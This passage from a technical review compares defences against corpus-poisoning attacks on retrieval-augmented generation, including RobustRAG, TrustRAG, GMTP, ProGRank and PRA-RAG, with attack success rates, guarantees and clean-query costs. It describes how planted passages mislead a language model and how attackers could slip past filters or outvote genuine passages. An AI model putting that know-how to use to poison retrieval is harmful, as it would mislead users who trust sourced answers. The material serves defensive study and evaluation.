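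With token masking alone, and each token hidden 10% of the time, a boost that depends on one word disappears in 10% of runs, for a consistency of 0.95. A string of five tokens that works only when all five are present stays intact in 59% of runs, for a consistency of 0.77. With ten such tokens, the consistency falls to 0.59. The test is therefore best at catching long strings whose tokens depend on one another.

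Masking removes about one word in ten from an inserted question in each run, but the question still closely resembles the query, so its gradient should stay fairly steady. The gradient of a fluent paraphrase that matches the query throughout should be steadier still. Yin and colleagues say their defence targets poison made by optimisation. The three attacks in their experiments, PoisonedRAG with HotFlip, LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG, all use gradient-tuned tokens rather than natural language alone. LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG tune tokens for both the retriever and the language model, and also include the query itself.

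### ProGRank, GMTP and GRADA compared

Yin and colleagues also ran GMTP and a third defence, GRADA, which doesn't mask anything. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) based *GRADA* on the observation that poisoned passages made to resemble the query often have little in common with the genuine ones. GRADA retrieves ten passages, links those that resemble each other, scores each by its links, as PageRank does with web pages, and keeps the top five. The strongest version also weakens links between passages that closely resemble the query.

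With GPT-3.5 Turbo on NQ, this version cut PoisonedRAG's answer attack success from 56% to 3%. On HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from different passages, it cut attack success from 59% to 10%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 64% to 50%. GRADA assumes that poisoned passages are a minority, and Zheng and colleagues planted only one per question. If several poisoned passages resemble each other, they can raise each other's scores.

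Yin and colleagues give the following answer attack success rates, averaged over the three attacks, with a language model judging the answers:

| Question set | No defence | GRADA | GMTP | ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.2% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| NQ | 75.6% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 0% |
| MS MARCO | 89.1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 0% |

When they instead searched the answers for the attacker's wording, ProGRank's rates were 1.1%, 0% and 3.3%, still the lowest on every dataset. GRADA and GMTP swapped places on both HotpotQA and NQ, so there is no good reason in the table to prefer either.

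All three defences stop most of these attacks, but the system often still fails to give the right answer. On NQ under attack, it answered correctly 57% of the time with GRADA, 38% with ProGRank and 28% with GMTP. ProGRank did best on HotpotQA, with 39%, and its effect on clean queries also varied across question sets. In a separate test with poison designed to evade ProGRank, attacks still rarely succeeded.

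The comparison is not quite fair to GMTP, because Yin and colleagues list a λ of 1.0 among its settings, ten times the value Kim and colleagues chose. Kim and colleagues warn that using the clean average without scaling it down removes too many relevant documents, which may explain GMTP's low accuracy here. The higher λ doesn't explain why GMTP let more attacks through than ProGRank, since a stricter filter should let fewer through.

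ProGRank's zeros may also come from only ten queries each. For several attacks, Yin and colleagues report its accuracy as 0.400 with a standard deviation of 0.516. For a yes-or-no measure, ten queries would give that deviation, while 100 would give 0.492. The deviations reported for GRADA and GMTP match samples of between 23 and 100 queries. If each zero does come from ten queries, a defence that let through a fifth of attacks would still score zero about one time in ten.

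The system also ranked only 50 genuine passages plus the poison for each query, instead of searching a collection of millions. Yin and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could run ProGRank on the best candidates from an ordinary search, but they leave testing this at scale to future work. ProGRank, like RAGMask, could not help if planted passages filled the whole candidate list.

### Running time

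Kim and colleagues present GMTP as a cheap defence. They report about 20% less delay than a perplexity filter and nearly 80% less than defences that make extra use of the language model. Yin and colleagues measured the whole pipeline, including the answer, and found GMTP slow:

| Defence | Seconds per query |
|---|---|
| GRADA | 0.90 |
| ProGRank | 4.73 |
| GMTP | 14.60 |

Both accounts can be true, because Kim and colleagues compare GMTP with slower methods and test fewer passages. GMTP needs at most 100 runs of BERT per query for ten passages with ten masks each, but would need up to 550 for the 50 genuine and five poisoned passages. If the time grows in proportion to the number of passages, and nearly all of GRADA's 0.9 seconds goes on retrieval and writing the answer, GMTP would add about 2.5 seconds for ten passages and ProGRank about 0.7, both still noticeable to someone waiting for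 an answer.

GMTP took three times as long as ProGRank. The number of runs can't explain the difference, because ProGRank computes 20 gradients per passage, or 1,100 for a pool of 55. The software is a more likely cause. For instance, the GMTP code may process masked passages one by one instead of in batches. An operator choosing between them on speed should therefore time both on the intended hardware.

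GMTP could also save computation by storing results, as RAGMask can with embeddings. If the system masks one token at a time, BERT's probability for each token depends only on the passage, so the operator could store these probabilities and compute only the gradients for each new query. ProGRank can't save work this way because all its gradients depend on the query.

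## Separating retrieved passages from one another and combining the results

GMTP and ProGRank test each retrieved passage, and the language model then processes the remaining passages together. One poisoned passage that the test misses can still determine the answer. A separation defence limits a poisoned passage's effect without having to detect it, so it can work even against a fluent falsehood, such as the claim that Mount Everest is in Spain, as long as enough other passages give the right location.

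*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first such defence with a mathematical guarantee. In its isolate-then-aggregate method, the language model answers from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

### How large a lead has to be

The guarantee is easiest to derive for multiple-choice questions, where each of the p passages produces one vote or an abstention. Suppose an attacker replaces m passages (m was a span length in RAGMask, but here it is a number of passages). As in Levine and Feizi's vote among classifiers, each replacement can at worst take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if

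votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2m.

Suppose seven of ten passages vote for one answer, one votes for another and two abstain. An attacker who replaces two passages can at worst narrow the vote from 7–1 to 5–3, which doesn't change the result, but replacing a third can produce a 4–4 tie.

An operator sees the votes only after any attack, but the same arithmetic works in reverse. If the observed lead is more than 2m, undoing m replacements couldn't change the winner. For example, an operator who sees a 7–1 vote and is confident that at most two of the passages are planted can conclude that the system would have given the same answer without them.

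Xiang and colleagues use a weaker condition for attackers who can add passages but not edit existing ones. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the top p − m genuine passages always remain, and the winner only needs a lead of more than m among those. In the example, suppose the three lowest-ranked passages produced the two abstentions and one vote for the winner. The other seven split 6–1, and three planted passages can narrow the vote only to 6–4. An attacker who can edit Wikipedia pages can choose which votes to remove, so the 2m condition is safer for collections that the public can edit.

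Both conditions guarantee a stable answer, but it can still be wrong. If most of the genuine passages are out of date, the vote will reliably produce an out-of-date answer.

### Combining free-text answers

Simple voting doesn't work well for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. RobustRAG has two ways around this. The first counts keywords:

1. The system divides the passages into groups of ω neighbours in the ranking. The default is ω = 1, which means one passage per group.
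2. The language model answers the question from each group, or says that it doesn't know.
3. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least min(αn, β), where n is the number of groups that gave an answer. For short answers, α = 0.2 and β = 3.
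5. The language model answers the question again from these keywords alone, without seeing any passages.

If eight of ten passages give an answer, the threshold is 1.6, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers. If only one answer names Mount Fuji, "Fuji" is dropped. But if five or fewer passages give an answer, the threshold is 1 or lower, and a keyword from a single poisoned passage is kept. With ten passages, β has no effect at these settings, because αn is never more than 2. An operator who expects many abstentions should therefore test a higher α, although a higher value also removes more genuine keywords.

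The second way combines the passages while the model is writing. For each new token, the model calculates probabilities separately from each group of passages, and the system adds them up. If the top token leads the next by more than a margin η, the system uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token that the model would have chosen without any passages. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total, so m planted passages can change a lead by at most m. With η = 0, they cannot overturn a lead of more than m among the remaining genuine passages.

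Combining the results during decoding keeps more detail in long answers, but it needs the model's token probabilities. Keyword counting needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any model.

### What RobustRAG achieves against one poisoned passage

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question set, using ten passages from Google Search for each question. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of questions that the system is certain to answer correctly, whatever the attacker writes in one planted passage.

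| Question set and method | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed accuracy | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG | Answer attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no defence | 61% | none | 9% | 76% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 64% | 34% | 64% | 11% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 61% | 31% | 60% | 3% |
| NQ, no defence | 57% | none | 33% | 38% |
| NQ, keywords | 56% | 31% | 55% | 9% |
| NQ, decoding | 53% | 36% | 51% | 5% |

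The guarantee covers roughly half to two-thirds of the questions the system gets right without an attack. Measured accuracy under attack is much higher than the guaranteed level, which may mean the guarantee is pessimistic, PoisonedRAG is not the strongest attack, or both. Calculating guaranteed accuracy requires clean passages and the correct answers, so an operator can do it when testing the system in advance but not on live queries.

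### Three objections

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that processing passages separately requires each golden document to be enough by itself to answer the question, the retriever to find enough of these documents, and the language model to run once per document.

Separating passages is a serious problem for questions that combine facts from several of them. Xiang and colleagues didn't test such questions, but suggest splitting them into simpler ones. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested them in *TrustRAG*, when comparing RobustRAG with their own defence. With the model Mistral NeMo 12B and no attack, RobustRAG's keyword counting reduced accuracy by 24 points, from 78% to 54%, on HotpotQA, whose questions need several passages. Accuracy fell by 12 points on NQ and 10 on MS MARCO.

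A larger group size ω helps because the model can combine facts from passages in the same group. On RealtimeQA, decoding with Mistral 7B lost seven points of accuracy at ω = 1 and none at ω = 3. But ten passages make only four groups of up to three, so two planted passages could corrupt half of the groups. Grouping also can't help if the two passages needed to answer a question are far apart in the ranking.

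As for the second objection, abstentions keep irrelevant passages out of the vote but don't supply missing evidence. Xiang and colleagues accept that useful passages must outnumber malicious ones, and argue that otherwise even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages. Their use of Google Search probably helped, because several web pages often state the same fact, while passages in the usual NQ collection rarely do.

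The third objection, about response time, is the weakest. Ten short prompts take less time than ten copies of the full prompt, and they can run in parallel. Xiang and colleagues found that responses took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as usual across short answers and longer biographies. The largest relative increase, from 0.46 to 1.68 seconds, came from keyword counting with four worked examples in every prompt.

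### Choosing a central subset with PRA-RAG

RobustRAG combines answers. In July 2026, Tan, Zheng and colleagues, in *PRA-RAG*, proposed combining representations of the passages before the model writes anything. In the default set-up, the system does the following:

1. It retrieves eight passages and forms every possible subset of three, which makes 56 subsets.
2. It represents each subset as one long vector, made by joining the embeddings of its passages.
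3. It finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors, measuring distance by angle, and selects the subset at the centre.
4. It calculates a weighted average of the embeddings in that subset and gives this to the language model as context.

For models that accept only text, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B first turns the average back into words. The defence is weaker if the system instead gives the model the three selected passages as text. With Mistral 7B on NQ, this raised attack success from 1% to 9% and lowered accuracy under attack from 62% to 47%.

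The method relies on most subsets being free of poison, and one poisoned passage affects every subset that contains it. With n passages per subset and m poisoned passages, the guarantee requires C(p−m, n) to be more than half of C(p, n). For n = 3, the share of clean subsets is:

| Passages retrieved (p) | One poisoned | Two poisoned | Three poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 36% | 18% |
| 12 | 75% | 55% | 38% |
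| 16 | 81% | 65% | 51% |

The default settings guarantee nothing once two passages are poisoned. Retrieving more passages helps, but the number of subsets grows quickly. With Mistral 7B on NQ, the time per query rose from 6 seconds with 8 retrieved passages (p = 8) to 68 seconds with 16. Sampling 200 of the 560 subsets at p = 16 cut the time to 11 seconds.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is much weaker than RobustRAG's, because it limits how far an attack can move the selected vector but not how the answer can change. Under PoisonedRAG on NQ, the limit averaged 1.23 for Mistral 7B and 1.74 for Vicuna 7B. The formula uses an arccosine, so these are presumably radians, or about 70 and 100 degrees. Two unrelated vectors with hundreds of dimensions are often about 90 degrees apart, so these limits rule out very little.

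The measured results are better than the guarantee. Tan and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG with one poisoned passage among eight. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack and answer attack success:

| Model and question set | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, NQ | 61% / 26% / 46% | 67% / 66% / 9% | 60% / 62% / 1% |
| Mistral 7B, MS MARCO | 58% / 33% / 18% | 61% / 66% / 12% | 57% / 63% / 1% |
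| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 55% / 17% / 48% | 57% / 56% / 24% | 49% / 37% / 3% |
| Vicuna 7B, NQ | 67% / 31% / 45% | 48% / 40% / 8% | 53% / 49% / 1% |
| Vicuna 7B, MS MARCO | 73% / 35% / 33% | 59% / 40% / 7% | 63% / 68% / 1% |
| Vicuna 7B, HotpotQA | 55% / 23% / 43% | 44% / 31% / 10% | 50% / 49% / 0% |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rate throughout, and the rate never exceeded 9% in a wider test with six models and four attacks. But with Mistral 7B, RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack, by 19 points on HotpotQA. The better choice therefore depends on whether a wrong answer chosen by an attacker is much worse than any other wrong answer. Tan and colleagues describe clean accuracy as largely unaffected. That fits the Mistral results on NQ and MS MARCO, but Vicuna lost 14 points on NQ and ten on MS MARCO. PRA-RAG's clean accuracy with Mistral on HotpotQA is uncertain, because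 the paper gives it as 49% in one table and 38% in another.

In the same paper, RobustRAG took about 27 seconds per query on NQ, compared with under two seconds in its designers' tests of short answers. Both teams used Nvidia A100 hardware and a 7B Mistral model, so the implementation probably explains more of the gap than the method does.

PRA-RAG also assumes that poisoned subsets lie some distance from clean ones. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that no geometric method can guarantee choosing a clean subset when the two overlap. A poisoned passage that copies a genuine article about Everest and changes only the country would come close to such an overlap.

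### Blocking attention between passages

A language model processes each token by drawing on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. In an ordinary RAG prompt, the tokens of the fifth passage can draw on the first four passages. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) proposes blocking attention between passages, so that each passage's tokens can draw only on that passage and the instructions before it. The question and the answer come after the passages and can still draw on all of them.

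Blocking attention between retrieved passages takes a single run of the model and no voting, but it gives no guarantee, since a poisoned passage still feeds directly into the answer. It also requires control of the model's attention mask, so it can't be used with models available only through an API.

Dekel and colleagues placed poisoned passages directly among the retrieved ones, to test the generation condition separately. These are their NQ results for Llama 8B:

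| Poisoned passages | Attack success, standard attention | Attack success, blocked attention | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 17% | 33% → 37% |
| 1 of 10 | 36% | 10% | 35% → 37% |
| 2 of 5 | 52% | 39% | 25% → 23% |
| 2 of 10 | 47% | 24% | 27% → 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% | 43% | 20% → 20% |

The benefit shrinks as the share of poisoned passages grows. Accuracy also rises much less than attack success falls, because the model often gives a different wrong answer instead. The 17% in the first row may be too low, since an appendix gives 27% for what appears to be the same test, compared with 45% with standard attention.

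Dekel and colleagues suggest that standard attention lets poison distort the model's internal representations of genuine passages, but that can't be the main reason for these single-passage results. They put the poisoned passage last, and tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the poison couldn't affect those representations even with standard attention. When the poison came first, it could affect all the genuine passages, yet blocking attention between passages reduced attack success by a similar amount, from 42% to 28%. Perhaps poison is less persuasive when the model processes it without relating it to the other passages, but the experiments don't settle this.

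Blocking attention works well alongside a filter. RAGDefender, which looks for suspicious similarities among retrieved passages, cut attack success to 20% when three of ten passages were poisoned. Adding blocked attention cut it to 14%, but accuracy fell from 38% to 34%. When one of five passages was poisoned, attack success was 33% with RAGDefender alone and 17% with both defences. RAGDefender is weaker in this case because a single planted passage has no near-copies for it to detect.

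To measure how blocking attention affects accuracy when no documents are poisoned, Dekel and colleagues gave three models only the genuine passages needed for HotpotQA questions. Accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral. After fine-tuning on 1,000 HotpotQA examples with attention blocked, the models scored 92%, 79% and 80%. An operator who can fine-tune the model can therefore recover the lost accuracy. The standard models didn't get the same training, though, so blocking attention may still lower accuracy when both versions are fine-tuned.

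### Five poisoned passages for one question

All of these defences look best against one poisoned passage. In their evaluation of GMTP, Kim and colleagues also ran RobustRAG and TrustRAG against PoisonedRAG's five planted texts per question. Each cell gives answer attack success, then accuracy without an attack:

| Question set | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 80% / 59.5% | 54% / 38.5% | 11.5% / 36% |
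| HotpotQA | 89.5% / 34.5% | 86% / 26.5% | 16.5% / 24% |
| MS MARCO | 72.5% / 45% | 46% / 29.5% | 14% / 25.5% |

RobustRAG did badly on NQ although poisoned texts filled only about four of the ten places on average. The result depends on whether they outnumber the passages that state the right answer. Suppose that one passage gives the correct answer, five are poisoned and four yield no answer. With six answers, the keyword threshold is 1.2, so the system drops the correct keyword, which has a count of 1, and keeps the false one, which has a count of 5. The correct answer is then missing from the model's input when it writes the final answer, whereas an undefended model's input would have included the genuine passage.

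TrustRAG starts from the opposite assumption about agreement. To a voting system, several passages that agree are evidence for an answer. To TrustRAG, several passages that are too much alike are evidence of an attack, because attackers often generate all their texts for a question with the same model and the same prompt. It works in two stages:

1. The system sorts the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two clusters with the K-means algorithm and discards a suspiciously tight one. It first checks how much wording the passages share, so that it doesn't throw out genuine passages because one planted text is among them.
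2. The language model writes down what it already knows about the question. It compares this with the remaining passages, sets aside what conflicts or is irrelevant, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

The first stage gives little protection against a single planted text. With Mistral NeMo on NQ, Zhou and colleagues found that one PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 51% of questions without a defence, 40% with the first stage alone and 11% with both. The second stage therefore accounts for most of this reduction, but it depends on what the model knows. Mistral NeMo answered 70% of these questions correctly with no documents, compared with 69% using ordinary RAG, so the test was unusually favourable to the second stage.

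This probably also explains why Zhou and colleagues saw no loss of clean accuracy on NQ, while Kim and colleagues saw a loss of 23.5 points. Kim and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, which answered only 10% of NQ questions without documents when Xiang and colleagues tested it. The second stage is similarly unlikely to help much when an operator's documents contain private or recent information, whatever the model.

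*CleanBase* (2026) applies the clustering idea to the whole collection before anyone asks a question. It links each document to its nearest neighbours and flags groups in which every document is linked to every other. The paper reports that texts planted for the same question are consistently more alike than benign documents, but it compares them with randomly chosen benign documents, which are usually about different subjects. Product pages that share a template, or news reports based on the same press release, would be a harder test.

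### When most of the passages are poisoned

Voting cannot recover the right answer if poisoned passages outnumber the correct ones and agree with each other. RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are poisoned. Dekel and colleagues left out the case of three poisoned passages among five because they didn't expect a model to answer correctly. In the original PoisonedRAG attack on NQ, well over half of the retrieved passages are poisoned.

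Clustering can still work here because a large group of near-copies is easier to spot than a small one. It will probably fail if the attacker writes each text in a different style and from a different angle, and those texts would then also win the vote. Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of poisoned passages during retrieval before using RobustRAG, which is a good reason to combine RobustRAG with a filter or with RAGPart.

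Another option is to give some passages more weight than others. *ReliabilityRAG* looks for a large set of passages that don't contradict one another and favours those from more reliable sources, so a few trusted pages can outweigh a larger number of unknown ones. Xiang and colleagues avoid using search rank or dates in this way because attackers can manipulate both. For websites whose content changes, *RADAR*, by Chen, Lyu and colleagues, keeps a record of earlier evidence and weighs new passages against it. That should make it harder for a sudden batch of planted pages to overturn an established answer, but it could also delay a correction.

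Before choosing one of these defences, an operator can sample real questions and count how many of the top-p passages for each question contain the right answer on their own. To win the vote, an attacker needs to get one more planted passage than that into the results, so two are enough if the usual count is one, and seven are needed if it is six.

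## Measuring what a defence costs on clean queries

Most questions that reach a deployed system have nothing to do with an attack. A defence that makes retrieval worse therefore does so on nearly every query, while its protection matters on only a few. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the full figures for this cost in an appendix. These are the SR percentages for RAGPart (with N = 5) and RAGMask when nobody is attacking:

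| Collection and retriever | No defence | RAGPart, k = 1 | RAGPart, k = 3 | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, Contriever | 78 | 55 | 54 | 69 |
| NQ, ANCE | 55 | 20 | 18 | 35 |
| NQ, Multilingual E5 | 94 | 65 | 76 | 80 |
| NQ, GTE Large | 69 | 32 | 49 | 59 |
| **NQ, average** | **74** | **43** | **49** | **61** |
| FiQA, Contriever | 58 | 31 | 36 | 41 |
| FiQA, ANCE | 33 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| FiQA, Multilingual E5 | 79 | 53 | 60 | 67 |
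| FiQA, GTE Large | 64 | 28 | 43 | 47 |
| **FiQA, average** | **58.5** | **32** | **39** | **44** |

Compared with no defence, RAGPart at k = 3 lowers the average SR by a third on both collections, and RAGMask lowers it by 18% on NQ and 25% on FiQA. With ANCE on NQ, RAGPart loses two thirds of the successful queries. These losses are too large to fit Pathmanathan and colleagues' claims that both methods preserve utility and that the drop is "minimal".

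The choice of retriever matters about as much as the defence. Multilingual E5 with RAGPart finds a golden document for 76% of NQ queries, more than GTE Large (69%) or ANCE (55%) without a defence. With RAGMask it reaches 80%, which beats all three of the other retrievers undefended. An operator using ANCE could switch to E5, add either defence and retrieve better than before. But the operator could also switch to E5 without adding a defence, so the defence's effect on clean queries is still the drop from E5's undefended 94%.

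It is unclear which RAGMask setting produced these figures, because the SR table is labelled m = 1 and the table of attack results is labelled m = 10. If both labels are right, the tables measure clean-query performance and protection under different configurations, so they don't show what either configuration achieves overall. However, the m = 1 label is probably a misprint. For E5 on FiQA, the main tables give an SR of 67% and an AdvRAGgen success rate of 7%, and the separate settings test gives 66% and 7% for m = 10 with δ = 0.01. This match also suggests that the main experiments used the strictest threshold, so a milder one should reduce clean-query performance less.

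### From missed documents to wrong answers

Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test how either defence affects the accuracy of answers. When SR falls by 13 points, accuracy could fall by less, because the language model may have learned the answer in training or may find it in a passage that isn't marked as golden in the test set. Accuracy could also fall by more, because SR requires only one golden document. If a defence removes one of the two needed for a HotpotQA question, the question becomes unanswerable but SR doesn't fall.

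*Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval scores with the content of the resulting answers for 15 combinations of text retriever and reranker. Coverage scores, which count how many of the required facts the retrieved documents contain between them, predicted the content of the answers much better than scores based on relevance alone. The link was weaker in systems that search repeatedly, since these can rewrite a query after a poor first result. The tasks mostly called for long answers that combine many facts. SR is probably a better guide for short factual questions, but an operator whose users ask for summaries or reports should measure coverage.

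An operator can also directly test how changing the retrieved passages affects the answers. *ANN Search* (2026), a study of approximate search methods, starts from the idea that a passage which narrowly misses the exact top ten may serve the language model almost as well. It replaces up to 60% of the ten passages with the next nearest ones and grades the answers at each level of replacement. The same experiment would work with a defence's replacement passages, which may be much further from the query.

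Yin and colleagues scored answers to clean queries when they compared ProGRank with other defences. They used F1 for HotpotQA, exact match for NQ and ROUGE-L for MS MARCO, all on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the two answers share.

| Defence | HotpotQA (F1) | NQ (exact match) | MS MARCO (ROUGE-L) |
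|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.440 ± 0.026 | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 0.235 ± 0.017 |
| GRADA | 0.251 ± 0.130 | 0.150 ± 0.070 | 0.251 ± 0.045 |
| GMTP | 0.300 ± 0.078 | 0.100 ± 0.000 | 0.245 ± 0.012 |
| RAGuard | 0.431 ± 0.013 | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 0.235 ± 0.018 |
| ProGRank | 0.304 ± 0.009 | 0.225 ± 0.106 | 0.202 ± 0.101 |

ProGRank loses 31% of the undefended score on HotpotQA, and GMTP loses about the same. Kim and colleagues found no loss on that question set in their own test of GMTP, but they used a much milder threshold. RAGuard, a layered defence that checks passages by leaving them out one at a time, loses almost nothing, but it took about two minutes per query and 31% to 39% of attacks still succeeded.

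ProGRank's lead in the NQ column is very weak evidence of a real improvement. Yin and colleagues don't define the ± values, but all five in that column match what two runs would produce. ProGRank's 0.225 ± 0.106 fits scores of 0.15 and 0.30, and the undefended 0.175 ± 0.035 fits 0.15 and 0.20. Those scores require at least 20 questions per run. If each run had exactly 20, ProGRank's lead over the undefended system would be two questions out of 40. The MS MARCO differences are also too small to interpret, so ProGRank's only clear result is its loss on HotpotQA.

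### The same filter on different collections

A filter's clean cost on one collection is a poor guide to its cost on another. Kumar and Sahaym ran several defences on four collections and recorded how many genuine documents each removed at its own threshold. The result lists also contained PoisonedRAG texts, so these are losses under attack:

| Defence | Medical | Legal | NQ | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
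| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| RAGDefender | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 1.4% | 14.7% | 14.9% | 66.5% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check | 18.5% | 50.7% | 45.8% | 53.2% |

TrustRAG's clustering stage removed almost no genuine medical documents but two thirds of the financial ones, perhaps because financial passages resemble one another more. Besides raising false alarms, the contradiction check missed at least 79% of the poison on every collection. Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own versions of these defences, so some of the losses may come from the reimplementation. They also ran TrustRAG's original code on NQ, and it removed 12% of genuine passages, similar to their own version.

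A defence can reject more clean documents than its threshold was set to allow. DRS, which flags unusual embeddings, had a threshold meant to reject 1% of clean documents, but it rejected an average of 10% across the four collections. Kumar and Sahaym had calibrated the threshold on only 20 queries per collection, which may partly explain the difference.

### When the protection is worth the loss

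Whether a clean cost is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Let C be the fall in SR on queries with no attack, B the fall in retrieval attack success on attacked queries, and a the share of all queries that are attacked. Let h be the harm of one poisoned retrieval, counted in missed golden documents. The defence costs (1 − a)C per query and saves a·h·B, and these are equal when

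a = C / (C + hB).

On NQ, RAGMask lowers SR by 13.25 points. It lowers retrieval attack success by 53.3 points, from 58.75% to 5.4%, averaged over the four retrievers and four attacks. If a poisoned retrieval is as bad as a missed document, the defence does more good than harm only when attackers target more than about 20% of queries. At that rate, 2,000 out of 10,000 queries would be attacked, and RAGMask would prevent 1,066 poisoned retrievals but lose a golden document on about 1,060 of the other 8,000 queries.

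If a poisoned retrieval is 100 times worse than a missed document, RAGMask breaks even when about 0.25% of queries are attacked, or 25 in 10,000. It would then prevent about 13 poisoned retrievals and cause 1,322 missed documents. That may be a good trade for a system that advises on drug doses, but users would mostly notice the missed documents.

| Defence and collection | C | B | Break-even, h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 100 |
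|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGMask, NQ | 13.25 | 53.3 | 20% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| RAGMask, FiQA | 14.75 | 61.5 | 19% | 2.3% | 0.24% |
| RAGPart (k = 3), NQ | 24.75 | 56.3 | 31% | 4.2% | 0.44% |
| RAGPart (k = 3), FiQA | 19.5 | 61.9 | 24% | 3.1% | 0.31% |

The same formula can compare the two defences. On NQ, RAGPart prevents about three more poisoned retrievals per 100 attacked queries than RAGMask but lowers SR by 11.5 points more. Even with h = 100, this trade-off is worthwhile only if attackers target more than 3.8% of queries. The main reason to prefer RAGPart is therefore that it needs less computation per query.

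The retrievers behind these averages differ widely. With h = 1, the break-even share for RAGMask on NQ ranges from 10% with Contriever, which is easy to attack and loses little SR, to 26% with ANCE. The averages also include the weak HotFlip attacks, which a sensible attacker wouldn't use. Against AdvRAGgen alone, the average for RAGMask falls from 20% to 15%.

The formula also ignores any golden documents that the defence loses on attacked queries. If it loses them at the same rate as on clean queries, the break-even share becomes C/(hB), which is 25% instead of 20% for h = 1 and almost unchanged for h = 100. Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't measure SR under attack, and removing poison also frees places for golden documents, so the true share could be higher or lower than the formula gives.

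The hardest number to estimate is h, which depends on how often retrieving a poisoned document or missing a golden one changes the answer, and on how bad each wrong answer is. A camping stove in a list of kettles is a nuisance, perhaps no worse than a missing kettle review. A false drug dose that looks well sourced could be thousands of times worse than "I don't know". An operator who handles both kinds of query could switch RAGMask on only for the dangerous subjects. Doing the same with RAGPart would require keeping the ordinary index as well.

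Kumar and Sahaym apply a similar rule to single documents. If letting a poisoned document through is ρ times as harmful as blocking a genuine one, the filter should block any document whose probability of being poisoned is at least 1/(1 + ρ). The threshold is 50% for ρ = 1 and about 5% for ρ = 20. The rule depends on the detector's probabilities being accurate, and standard tests may not reveal whether they are. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, the rule's threshold led to the same decisions as a fixed threshold of 50%. In the extreme cases, the detector's scores were all close to 0 or 1, so any threshold in between would have given the same decisions.

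### Refusing to answer

Tan and colleagues, who designed PRA-RAG, instead look for the lowest attack success rate among defences that keep accuracy above a minimum set by the user. They include the minimum because a system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. With five planted passages per question, the system gave the attacker's value for 22% of 150 questions. The defence had three layers, one of which used a language model to check each answer against its cited evidence. Every configuration with that layer refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned queries, and clean accuracy fell by up to 74 points. In the main set of tests, the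 layer flagged answers only because it couldn't confirm them, never because it found that they contradicted their evidence.

Another layer, which admitted text only from a list of approved documents, didn't seem to make answers to clean queries worse in the configuration used. This was partly because the filter let unapproved text through. When the list left out a genuine amendment, the amendment's wording still reached the language model for 14 of 16 questions, through summaries that the filter didn't inspect. Poisoned text got through the same way. A near-zero effect on clean queries can therefore mean that a filter is precise, or that it isn't filtering very much.

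### Four answers to every question

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) proposes a protocol that measures a defence's side effects on clean queries together with the protection it provides. The operator runs each query on the clean collection and on the poisoned one, with and without the defence, and saves the four answers. The language model, its settings and the attacker's target answer stay the same. The operator then marks which of the four answers contain the target.

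Dahal and Xiong used 100 queries each from HotpotQA and NQ, PoisonedRAG texts, Contriever with p = 5, and Llama 3 8B. They adapted TrustRAG and RobustRAG's keyword method to run on the same saved passages, so their results may not match the original versions. These are the HotpotQA counts for TrustRAG, with an answer counted if the target string appears anywhere in it:

| Collection | No defence | TrustRAG |
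|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One planted passage per question | 60 | 60 |

The number of target answers stayed at 60 because TrustRAG prevented 20 and introduced 20 others, on questions where the undefended system had not given the target. Testing only the attacks that had worked on the undefended system would show TrustRAG stopping a third of them, but would miss the 20 it introduced.

Subtracting the clean counts to isolate the effect of the poison makes the result more misleading. Poisoning adds 43 target answers without the defence and 31 with it, an apparent improvement of 12. This improvement comes entirely from TrustRAG giving more target answers on clean queries. Dahal and Xiong therefore advise reporting the net reduction under attack separately from the change on clean queries.

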